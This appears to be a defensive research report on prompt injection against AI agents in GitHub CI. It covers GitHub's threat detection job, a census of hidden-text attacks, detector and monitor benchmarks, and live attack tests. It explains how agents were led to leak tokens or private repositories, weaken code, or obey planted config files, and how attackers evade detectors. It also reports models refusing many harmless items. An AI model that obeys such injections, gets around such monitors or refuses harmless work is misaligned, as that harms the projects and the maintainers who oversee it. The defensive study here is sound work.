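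Agents can also save notes for later runs, and a hijacked agent could use these to influence a more trusted run. The specification guards against this by keeping a separate branch of saved data for each integrity level, so a run at "none" can't write to the data of a run at "approved". The attack path against Cline relied on a similar weakness in the ordinary build cache.

### Protected files

Some files deserve special treatment because a change to them can affect the project's security long after the run ends. GitHub's *Threat Detection* gives a list of protected files, which includes:

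- files that list the project's dependencies, such as package.json;
- everything in the .github folder, including workflows;
- instruction files for the agent in use, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md;
- CODEOWNERS, which determines who must review particular code.

Protecting instruction files limits config-file injection. Without this protection, an attacker who hijacked one run could have the agent propose new instructions for every later run, and a busy maintainer might merge them along with a genuine bug fix.

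GitHub describes the default inconsistently. According to one passage, the request fails if a patch touches a protected file, but according to the table of options, the system opens the pull request and adds a review that requests changes and lists the files. Maintainers can avoid this ambiguity by explicitly setting the rule to block the request or to open an issue for a person to inspect. The check compares file names and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

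Fixed rules can count comments and compare file names, but they can't detect a misleading comment or a few lines of code that weaken a login check. According to the specification, a manipulated agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The threat detection job is meant to catch some of it.

### The threat detection job

This job runs automatically whenever a workflow has safe outputs, unless the maintainer turns it off. It has no write permission. GitHub's architecture guide explains that it examines only saved artifacts, without access to the live repository or the agent's running environment. The artifacts include:

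- the workflow's prompt, which shows what the maintainers wanted;
- the requests for comments, labels and other changes;
- the patch, if the agent changed any code.

The job gives these to a model with a security prompt. The model checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, using the workflow's purpose to judge whether a change is legitimate. A new dependency might be normal in a workflow that updates packages but suspicious in one that corrects spelling. Maintainers can add instructions for their project to the standard prompt, such as to check for a particular kind of database flaw.

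The verdict has three true-or-false fields, `prompt_injection`, `secret_leak` and `malicious_patch`, and a list of reasons. According to GitHub's *gh-aw-threat-detection*, the model records the verdict by running a command that checks its format. The program accepts the first valid verdict as final, then stops the model to save time and money. It reads the verdict only from a private file, so other text in the model's output can't be mistaken for the result.

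Inspection costs extra because it is a separate model session. Its default budget is currently 400 AI credits, or $4 at the rate Rojas gives, on top of the agent's own budget.

Maintainers can run other scanners before, after or instead of the model. GitHub's examples include TruffleHog, which searches for credentials, and Semgrep, which looks for dangerous patterns in code. These tools don't interpret text as instructions, so they aren't vulnerable to prompt injection, but each finds only the kinds of problem it was built to detect.

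A scanner that a maintainer adds also needs testing. GitHub's June 2026 guide includes a short example for Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The example accepts any reply that contains the letters "safe", so a maintainer who copied it would have a scanner that also accepts "unsafe". GitHub also points to a more complete version in its repository.

### A proposed pull request

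Suppose an issue reports that a web application crashes when a user leaves a date empty. The issue also contains a planted instruction to weaken the login check. An agent has permission to fix bugs and propose pull requests, and it follows both requests. In blocking mode, the following happens:

1. The agent edits its copy of the code and asks to open a pull request titled as a date fix. The server records the title and description in the request file.
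2. The agent's job ends. The system masks any workflow secrets it recognises, then saves the request and a patch containing both code changes.
3. The detection job downloads the prompt, the request and the patch to a new runner.
4. The model finds that the date fix matches the task but that nothing in the task explains the login change. It sets `malicious_patch` to true and gives its reason.
5. The detection job fails, so the write job doesn't run. The project gets no new branch or pull request.

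In warning mode, the model's verdict in step 4 is the same, but the write job still runs. It applies the fixed rules and opens the pull request with a caution notice, a "needs-review" label and a review requesting changes. If the patch also changes a protected file, the system puts both concerns in one review. The malicious code reaches the pull request, but a maintainer can still reject it.

The example assumes that the model notices the login change. If it misses the change and no protected file is involved, the pull request opens without a warning in either mode. GitHub's descriptions of the job don't include detection rates, so how often models miss such changes would have to be measured.

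### How the detector has changed

In November 2025, GitHub described the same three categories, and an architecture diagram from later that month also lists them. At that time, GitHub ran the check with the workflow's own Claude or Copilot *engine* (the vendor's agent software, which may offer several models).

By May 2026, the architecture guide listed secret leaks, malicious patches and "policy violations", such as unauthorised operations, but not prompt injection. Only the description seems to have changed, not the detector, because the verdict still had a field for prompt injection and none for policy violations.

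Also in May, GitHub moved the detector out of the main system into a separate program, which made it possible to test and release the detector on its own. Its maintainers can also rerun it on saved artifacts from an earlier run to compare models or investigate a verdict.

GitHub's specification from that month describes a two-pass check. In the quick first pass, a model without tools received the artifacts, shortened if necessary, and filled in the verdict. If the verdict's three fields were all false and its format was valid, the check ended there. Any suspicion, uncertainty or technical error led to a second pass by the full detector.

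This design saved money on ordinary changes, but an attack that the quick model missed would never reach the more thorough one. By June, GitHub had dropped the quick pass and returned to a single session with the full engine. GitHub didn't give a reason in its description of the new version.

### Warning or blocking

The most important change is in how the workflow responds to the verdict. In April 2026, GitHub described a job that blocked every proposed change if the model found a threat. The run also stopped if the detector failed, for example because of a network problem. The May specification likewise required the workflow to fail if any of the three fields was true.

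Threat detection now runs in warning mode by default. In the settings reference as of late November 2026, `continue-on-error` is true unless the maintainer changes it. A detection failure then produces a warning, and the proposed changes go ahead with a caution notice and a "needs-review" label. If the setting is false, a detection failure blocks the changes.

Warning mode applies to detected threats as well as technical faults, although "detection failures" could mean only the latter. In GitHub's *Honor detection continue-on-error when external detector result file is missing* (2026), a code change from June, several automated test comments appear under a notice that the detector found potential threats. The notice requires manual review before any further automation, but the comments had already been posted.

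| Result of the inspection | Warning mode (default) | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| No threat found | Changes go ahead | Changes go ahead |
| Threat found | Changes go ahead with a warning | No changes |
| Detector produces no result | Changes go ahead with a warning | No changes |

The same code change fixed the case in the last row. Until then, a detector that left no result file could stop a run even in warning mode. GitHub's maintainers considered this a bug because a temporary fault in the detector could make an otherwise successful run fail. After the change, a missing file stops the run only in blocking mode.

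In a test of the new code, the detector couldn't start because the Claude program wasn't installed in the expected location. The detector inspected nothing, but GitHub still marked the detection job as successful, and the test agent's comments went out with warnings. The warnings had the heading "agentic threat detected", which is also used for real findings. Only the smaller text below explained that the detector had produced no result. Maintainers who see this heading after routine faults may learn to ignore it.

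Some of GitHub's other descriptions are out of date. Its June guide still describes the run as stopping when detection fails, although it also describes warnings that let a change proceed. GitHub's overview of the system describes a job that "blocks suspicious ones", without mentioning that this is no longer the default. A maintainer who relies on either could believe that suspicious changes are blocked when, by default, they only trigger a warning.

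A warning on a flagged pull request can arrive in time, because the pull request doesn't affect the main code until somebody merges it. The review that requests changes also helps, though on GitHub it prevents merging only if the project's rules require approval. A flagged comment, however, takes effect as soon as it appears, so if it contains a private key, the key is already public when a maintainer reads the warning.

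By default, the system also records warnings in a tracking issue, which helps with changes that have no text, such as adding a label. But someone still has to read that issue and undo any harmful changes. A project whose agent reads private data and posts in public has good reason to choose blocking mode, even if false alarms and outages stop some legitimate work.

### What the detector can miss

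The detector's model is open to prompt injection just as the agent's is, and an attacker may have influenced much of the text it reads. The prompt can include an issue written by a stranger, the agent may repeat planted text in its comments, and a patch can contain misleading explanations. Attackers already target agents that screen issues, and controlling the detector's verdict would be at least as useful to them.

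The design limits what an attacker could gain by manipulating the detector. The detector can't write to the repository, and GitHub's specification forbids giving it any repository secrets except those it needs to use the model. The specification also requires that the agent under inspection be unable to alter the result. An attacker who manipulated the detector would therefore most likely get a false "safe" verdict, and the fixed rules would still apply.

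The detector's listed inputs also don't include a full record of what the agent read and did. If the agent used a tool to fetch a hostile issue, the detector may receive only the resulting request, such as one for an ordinary label. The detector doesn't have the live repository either, so it may be unable to determine how a short patch affects code elsewhere in the project.

A further weakness is that the detector uses the agent's engine by default. If a model fails to recognise a trick while fixing a bug, a related model may also fail to recognise it during inspection. The security prompt gives the detector a different task, so it may still catch what the agent missed, but the two are more likely to fail together than two unrelated checks.

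Maintainers can run detection on a different engine from the agent's, or on a different model within the same engine. A model from another vendor might catch mistakes that the first vendor's models have in common, but it requires another account and credential. If the detector doesn't support the project's engine, detection defaults to Copilot, so the agent and the detector already use different engines.

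GitHub advises treating detection as "advisory" and combining it with narrow permissions, human review and repository protections. In its description of the detector, GitHub warns, "Do not treat a 'safe' result as a security guarantee."

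## How well can a detector tell malicious instructions from ordinary text?

Attacks on agents are so rare across GitHub that even a very accurate detector would raise far more false alarms than true ones. In a project that attackers have targeted, a larger share of the alarms would be true, but the detector would still have to work on the text that agents read, and several popular detectors do badly on it. The evidence comes from one large search of GitHub and from tests of detectors other than GitHub's own.

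### What hidden text on GitHub is for

The 43 attacks described earlier came out of a much larger census of hidden text. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that people opened between June and September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million older items and comments from GH Archive, an incomplete public record of activity on GitHub. They then narrowed the collection in stages:

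| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, leaving out routine markers from known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a small, fast model flagged | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items left after removing text from projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Items that human reviewers confirmed as hidden text for an AI | 2,281 |
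| Attacks | 43 |

That is about one attack in 3.3 million items. The template stage matters because GitHub copies a project's template, including its hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. Without that stage, 60% of what the stronger model kept would have appeared to be written by whoever opened the issue or pull request.

In two thirds of the confirmed findings (1,519 of 2,281), projects were instructing or coordinating their own agents. HTML comments are convenient for this because they don't appear on the page that people read. Several agents can also share notes through an issue. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Five projects account for more than half of these findings, but the practice is spreading. Between June and September, the rate rose from 1.9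 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests.

Another 374 findings steered what an AI writes, for example by asking a project's AI reviewer to comment in Japanese. A further 345 were defensive, such as notes telling contributors' agents to leave a section of the pull request for a human to fill in.

All of these, like the attacks, are instructions to an AI that people can't see on the page. Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. The same sentence can be configuration when a maintainer posts it and an attack when a stranger does, so a detector that receives only the text can't tell which it is.

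An attacker could also copy a project's own markers, since anyone who can comment could post one. The census found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker imitate a marker that a project really uses, but they didn't check whether the programs that read these markers verify who posted them.

Of the 24 attacks that addressed a particular agent, 17 targeted issue triage agents, five targeted CI agents and two targeted code review agents. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist, six have more than 10,000 stars and 12 have fewer than 10.

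### Keywords and classifiers

Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub content for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. These included 53 passages of ordinary English that happened to contain a listed phrase, 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software that filters or detects injections. Programmers discuss prompt injection far more often than they attempt it, at least in words that a keyword list would match.

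The two models in the census did better, but their "attack" label was still nearly always wrong. After the template stage, 1,019 items carried that label, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of them. Another 101 were projects' own markers, whose commanding tone resembles an attack, and 56 were defensive notes or attempts to steer an AI's writing. The remaining 830 weren't findings, but the study excludes injections that owners planted to test their own agents, and some of the 830 may have been of that kind.

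The models also misclassified 11 of the 43 attacks as text that merely steers what an AI writes, so they recognised 74% of the known attacks. The true figure may be lower, since no reviewer saw the items the models discarded.

Together, this classifier and the template stage wrongly labeled 987 of 4.9 million items as attacks. That false-alarm rate of about 0.02% is good by the usual standards, but 97% of the attack labels were wrong because attacks were so rare.

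### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of all inspected items that are real attacks. Suppose the base rate is *b*, the detector catches a share *d* of the attacks, and it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the harmless items. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, is then:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a detector catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On all 142.7 million items, it would raise about 142,700 false alarms and 43 true ones, or roughly 3,300 false alarms per attack. If it screened only the 4.9 million items with hidden text, it would raise about 4,900 false alarms, or 114 per attack. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 55 hours to find one attack in the first case and about two hours in the second.

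Screening only hidden text misses none of the 43 attacks because the census covered only hidden text. In practice, it would miss every attack in visible text.

To raise only one false alarm per attack across all the items, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.3 million. A test with a few thousand harmless texts is too small to show whether a detector achieves that rate.

The count of 43 is a lower bound. The census leaves out visible text, code and agents' instruction files, and it covers comments only through GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issues that the full collection recorded. GH Archive also lacks the text of pull requests after 9 October 2025, so that text is missing until the full collection begins in June. But even if there were a hundred times as many attacks, the imaginary detector would still raise 33 false alarms for each attack over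 all the items.

### Different odds for one project

Maintainers only have to screen their own repositories, and attacks are concentrated in a few places. The census lists four attacks on Gemini CLI, from issue 21573 in March to issue 28901 in August. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so those four were among roughly 7,300 items, or about one in 1,800. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the imaginary detector would have raised about two false alarms for each attack. Counting from the first attack to the last makes attacks look slightly more common than they were, but they were still more than a thousand times as common as the GitHub average.

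*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud by synthetic voices and video, gives a similar example. One interaction in a thousand is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks but also interferes with 0.1% of honest interactions. At those rates, 47.4% of its interventions are correct. The paper recommends checking only at important decision points, where a larger share of interactions are attacks.

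Inspecting the agent's proposed changes, as GitHub's threat detection job does, is a check of this kind. It runs only when an agent has produced something, so it handles far fewer items than a filter on everything people post. Whether attacks are more common among those items depends on the agent. An injection shows up in the output only if the agent obeyed it, so if the model resists nearly every injection, even fewer attacks reach the inspection. In blocking mode, a false alarm also does more harm than it would in a filter on posts, because it discards work the project has already paid for.

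### Would the 43 attacks have worked?

The replay against five models, described earlier, gives some idea of how many of the attacks would reach the output. Nakibly and Babo ran every item a second time with the hidden HTML comments removed. They counted a model as obeying only if it took the attacker's action when the comments were present but not when they were removed.

The small model gpt-5.6-luna obeyed eight attacks, or 19% of the total. It was most vulnerable to attempts to corrupt a decision, obeying four of eight, compared with four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

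The stronger models sometimes returned no answer at all. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 22 of the 43 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16. This stops the attack, but an attacker could also use it to keep a bug report from being processed. Some of these refusals had nothing to do with the hidden text, since Opus still refused six items and Sonnet four without it.

No model carried out any of the attackers' instructions once the HTML comments were removed. But stripping comments doesn't stop visible instructions, and it also deletes projects' own markers. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text from the project's members and bots.

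### Popular detectors on agents' inputs

Many developers put a ready-made detector in front of their agent, usually a small model that reads each tool result and drops the suspicious ones. They tend to choose it by its score on a public benchmark. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used fifteen detectors and three benchmarks to check whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA, the most familiar of the three for testing detectors, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

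Liu obtained text that was certain to be harmless by running the tool calls that correctly solve each AgentDojo and τ-bench task, with no language model involved, and recording the results. Liu then planted published attacks in the simulated data and reran the calls. Any result that changed contained an injection.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm column uses each detector's normal setting on AgentDojo. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector until it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark, then measured the share of injections it caught.

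| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
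| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard is the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. At its normal setting, it also flags ordinary results, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would fail 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks even with no attacker present.

PIGuard's high score on BIPIA is explained by its published training data, which contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Training on them didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with an attack it hadn't. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the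 three benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, which is the kind of input the agent benchmarks test.

Low scores on BIPIA may be weaker evidence against a detector than they seem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that many of BIPIA's "attacks" are harmless requests, such as to recommend a book or translate an answer, so a detector that lets them through is arguably right.

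Detector rankings were more consistent across benchmarks for false alarms than for detection. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ for detection was 0.01. A maintainer can therefore learn something useful by running a detector on the agent's ordinary inputs and counting the alarms, which requires no attacks.

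Inputs from software projects contain a lot of markup. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless passages from GitHub READMEs, mostly because of tables, badges and links. Removing the markup reduced this to 5.6%. Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every harmless README passage.

Even the best detectors here would raise too many false alarms to screen GitHub at large. The detection figures are for a 1% false-alarm rate, ten times the rate in the imaginary example, which would mean about 33,000 false alarms for each known attack. Some detectors had lower rates at their normal settings, but the test's 339 harmless AgentDojo results are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from zero.

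### Harmless text that resembles an attack

People working on software often write about security, and detectors often flag this text as malicious when it is harmless. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them on 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics from public collections. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The same detector flagged 31% of the harmless prompts.

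A larger test set included harmless prompts written to be difficult, and the detector gave about a third of them an attack probability of at least 90%. Raising the threshold would therefore not stop it from flagging many of them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none at which any of their detectors kept its F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless security prompts.

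Another of their detectors, based on the small model DistilBERT, made the opposite error on code by missing attacks. It caught only 43.5% of attacks written in programming language, compared with over 99% of those in medical, legal or financial language.

Some detectors, called *probes*, are simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the agent's model as it processes a tool result. They need access to the model's internals, so a project could use one only with a model it runs itself. Probes score close to perfect in the usual tests, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that the tests are too easy. They trained a classifier on only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on AUROC without any access to the model or the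 words.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so guessing gives 0.5. The harmless examples here came from other moments in the same conversations, so the classifier could achieve a high AUROC by learning when injections tend to arrive and that they make tool results longer.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six open models, standard probes typically flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. When they added such cases to the training data as harmless examples, the false alarm rates fell to 17% and 11%.

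The improved probes also raised few false alarms in applications that weren't in the training data. But with a threshold carried over from the training applications, they caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in these new applications, compared with 95% in familiar ones. The same training data cut a simple text filter's false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%. For a project with its own detector, training on ordinary issues and harmless look-alikes may therefore help as much as training on more attacks.

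### Judging what the agent did

A detector can also look for signs that an agent has already been hijacked. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no study tried a different share. The researchers then tested their own detectors on cases where attacks were rarer.

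One detector used the agent's choice of tools and simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. It had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of the hijacked runs and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of the others. If 2% of runs are hijacked, the formula above gives a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If one run in a thousand is hijacked, the precision is 0.4%.

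The choice of harmless runs made almost as much difference. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones. Two studies that report precision at the same attack rate may therefore not be comparable.

The trained detectors also failed on new data. Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. All performed about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. A text-based detector trained and tested on AgentDojo reached 0.996, but mostly by recognising the benchmark's attack templates. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

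A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo. It gives a general-purpose language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. GitHub's threat detection job works similarly. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a 2% attack rate, however, its precision was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, its precision was below 8% with both models.

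A language model can recognise an injection and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to do. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked only to classify it. In the other 26%, it failed both times. This is some evidence for running a separate check even when the check uses the agent's own model, as GitHub's threat detection job does by default. The frontier model with the fewest false alarms, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

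A model's internal activity shows a similar gap between detecting an attack and following it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted five methods that read this activity and tested them on two open models, with 2,000 attacks per model. It separated attacks that changed the model's answer from those that didn't. PIShield, which looks for the presence of an injection, was better at detecting the failed attacks on both models. On a Gemma model, its AUROC was 0.980 for failed attacks and 0.821 for successful ones.

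Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, showed the reverse. On a Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones. Obvious injections may be easier than subtle ones both to detect and to refuse. A detector can therefore have a good average score and still be weak against the attacks that succeed. The study covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, so a different method could be best for another agent.

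### CodeSentinel

Most of these detectors treat their input as prose, but a coding agent also reads programs, where an instruction can sit in a comment, a piece of quoted text or even a variable's name. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built a detector that uses the structure of the code. It first breaks a file into its grammatical parts and picks out comments, quoted text, names and blocks of code that look prominent but have little connection to the rest of the program. These parts then go through three layers:

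1. The first looks for suspicious phrases, strange characters and prominent code that the program barely uses.
2. The next uses a small local model to measure how unexpected each fragment is. It scores each part separately, since a short attack would barely change the average for a whole file.
3. The last replaces a part with a neutral equivalent and measures how much the local model's prediction changes. If renaming one variable turns "vulnerable" into "safe", the name is suspect.

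The last layer is the slowest, so it checks only parts that the other layers have let through and that look unusual in context. CodeSentinel then removes or neutralises the flagged parts from the copy sent to the coding model, leaving the repository unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues tested the detector on six published families of attacks, which mostly try to make a model write insecure code or overlook a flaw. Its average F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.70, 0.51 and 0.30 for three earlier detectors. Its scores ranged from 0.90 on a family of unnatural-looking fragments to 0.66 on a family that misleads a code reviewer's reasoning. The earlier detector CodeGarrison did better on a family of decoys, scoring 0.85 against 0.79.

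Cleaning the code also made attacks on commercial models less successful:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |

These are small or older models, and 6% to 8% of the attacks still worked. The cleaning also altered harmless code. The code still compiled, but on one set of programming exercises the share of programs that passed their tests fell by about six percentage points. On a benchmark built from real repositories, the exact-match score fell by about 33 points, mainly because the cleaning had reworded the code. An agent that edits files needs their exact text, so this could be a nuisance in a CI pipeline even when the code's meaning is unchanged.

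The test used matched pairs of harmless and malicious samples, so an F1 score of 0.80 is weak evidence of precision in a repository where almost every file is harmless. CodeSentinel also examines one piece of context at a time and doesn't fully handle attacks spread across several files or agents that work through many steps.

### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the detection rates above come from fixed collections of attacks that weren't written to beat the detector being tested. Liu therefore treats the rates in that study as upper bounds. Attackers on GitHub have some opportunity to adapt, since they can read a public project's workflow files.

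CodeSentinel's score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 against three attacks that Cheng and colleagues designed with knowledge of how it works. They call the score F1 in one place and AUROC in another. Abbasi and colleagues found a simple change to the injected text that cut the share of hijacked runs one detector caught from 77% to 3%. They measured only the detector's scores, not whether the altered attacks would still have fooled an agent.

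Malicious text that is harder to detect isn't always more effective. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested injections that tamper with the user's own task. In one condition, rewriting the injections to evade a detector lowered its detection rate from 98.9% to 74.3%. But when a related defence removed suspicious content during the agent's run, the rewriting raised the attacks' success rate only from 1.7% to 2.4%.

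Other defences have performed much worse. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies in which attackers adapted to the defence they faced. In one, all eight defences against planted instructions failed more than half the time. In the other, attacks on twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from each failure over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter has an easier task than most of the detectors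 here, because it only has to stop particular secrets from getting out and doesn't have to decide whether a bug report is honest or a code change is malicious.

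## Which defences held in live tests, and what did they cost?

*GitInject* tested nine attacks on working CI pipelines, then repeated them with defences in place. Changing one setting stopped three of the attacks without any loss of useful work. Refusing automatic reviews to outsiders was the only defence that stopped all nine by itself. The attacks that survived most defences made an AI reviewer overlook a flaw or increased the bill, but they stole nothing.

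### Attacks on real runners

For each test, the researchers' program creates a public repository, adds a workflow with the secrets it needs, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow on an ordinary runner. When the run ends, the program records the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid for all the runs, so they put no outside project at risk.

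The researchers tested five workflows from four providers. Two used the Claude Code action, one to review pull requests and one to triage issues. The other three used Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. The workflows followed the vendors' published examples, except that the researchers switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target`, because a run on a fork's pull request would otherwise have no access to the project's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. In every workflow, the agent started without a maintainer's approval.

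The eleven attacks tried to steal credentials, corrupt a review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the model bill. Not every attack suits every workflow, so the researchers had 23 combinations of attack and workflow, of which 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each provider's workflow was open to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

For most attacks, the program checks the repository to determine whether the attack succeeded, for example by looking for a token in a comment, so the result doesn't depend on what the hijacked agent claims. Attacks that corrupt a review are harder to score because success means that a warning is missing, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each review and checked every verdict themselves.

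The researchers ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result. Five runs are too few to establish a precise success rate. By their calculation, an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 57%.

Issue text, the labeller's main risk, proved a weak means of attack. The researchers tried to use it to steal a GITHUB_TOKEN from the Claude, Gemini and Cline workflows, and failed with all seven models they tested. But they got Cline's agent, running the small model gpt-4o-mini, to list its owner's private repositories in a public reply. Anyone could start that workflow by mentioning Cline in a comment, so a check on who can start a run would have prevented the attack.

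### Why simulators got it wrong

Most research on prompt injection uses simulated tools, which are cheaper and faster than real ones. To find out what simulation misses, the researchers rebuilt ten of their tasks in three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. In all three, the agent's commands produce imitation results. Liu and others have used AgentDojo to test detectors.

Six of the ten tasks depended on something that exists only on a live runner, such as a stored credential. Two were attacks that a real sandbox or network rule blocks. The last two were controls that a simulator can represent in full. The researchers combined the ten tasks with five models and two agent jobs, giving 100 cases. Of the 69 attacks that worked in all three simulators and had a corresponding live result, 14 succeeded on real runners and 55 failed.

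| Simulator | Live successes it predicted (of 14) | Live failures it predicted as successes (of 55) | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that actually succeeded (71.4%), and the other two missed all of them. Their higher agreement with the real outcomes is misleading, because predicting that every attack would fail would also be right in 55 of the 69 cases.

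Simulators miss these attacks because they contain no GITHUB_TOKEN. On a real runner, the standard component for downloading a project's code leaves the token in a file for later Git commands, so an agent that obeys an instruction to look for the token finds it. In a simulator, the same agent gets an empty reply, and the simulator records a failed attack even though the model did what the attacker wanted.

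AgentDojo's eight false predictions were attacks that it counted as successes because it lacks two defences present on the real runners. There, a sandbox removed the GITHUB_TOKEN from the environment of the commands that the agent ran, and a network rule blocked uploads to outside servers. This is modest but direct evidence that both defences worked. Three simpler attempts at theft also failed against limits like these before the researchers found the stored token.

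GitHub's own rules can also defeat an attack. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ways to attack a workflow in which an agent repairs failing tests. It proposed planting text in a test's error message, which the agent would read in the logs. When they tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it depended on a detail about the pull request that GitHub leaves blank for forks. The researchers dropped the attack. In a simulator without that rule, it would have looked like a severe flaw.

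The researchers chose tasks that would expose the gap between simulated and live tests, so AgentDojo's miss rate on them doesn't apply to attacks in general. A simulator that included the runner's files and credentials would miss fewer attacks. But the result is a reason to distrust a claim that a CI agent is safe when the only evidence is a simulated test.

### Instructions that arrive as configuration

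The most successful attacks used config-file injection. When a workflow reviews a pull request, it usually downloads the project as it would look after the merge, so any instruction file the contributor added or changed is on the runner before the agent starts.

The agent's software then gives that file special authority. Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory. Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md. The Claude Code action tells the model that CLAUDE.md contains essential repository instructions it must follow. All three do this before the model reads any of the pull request.

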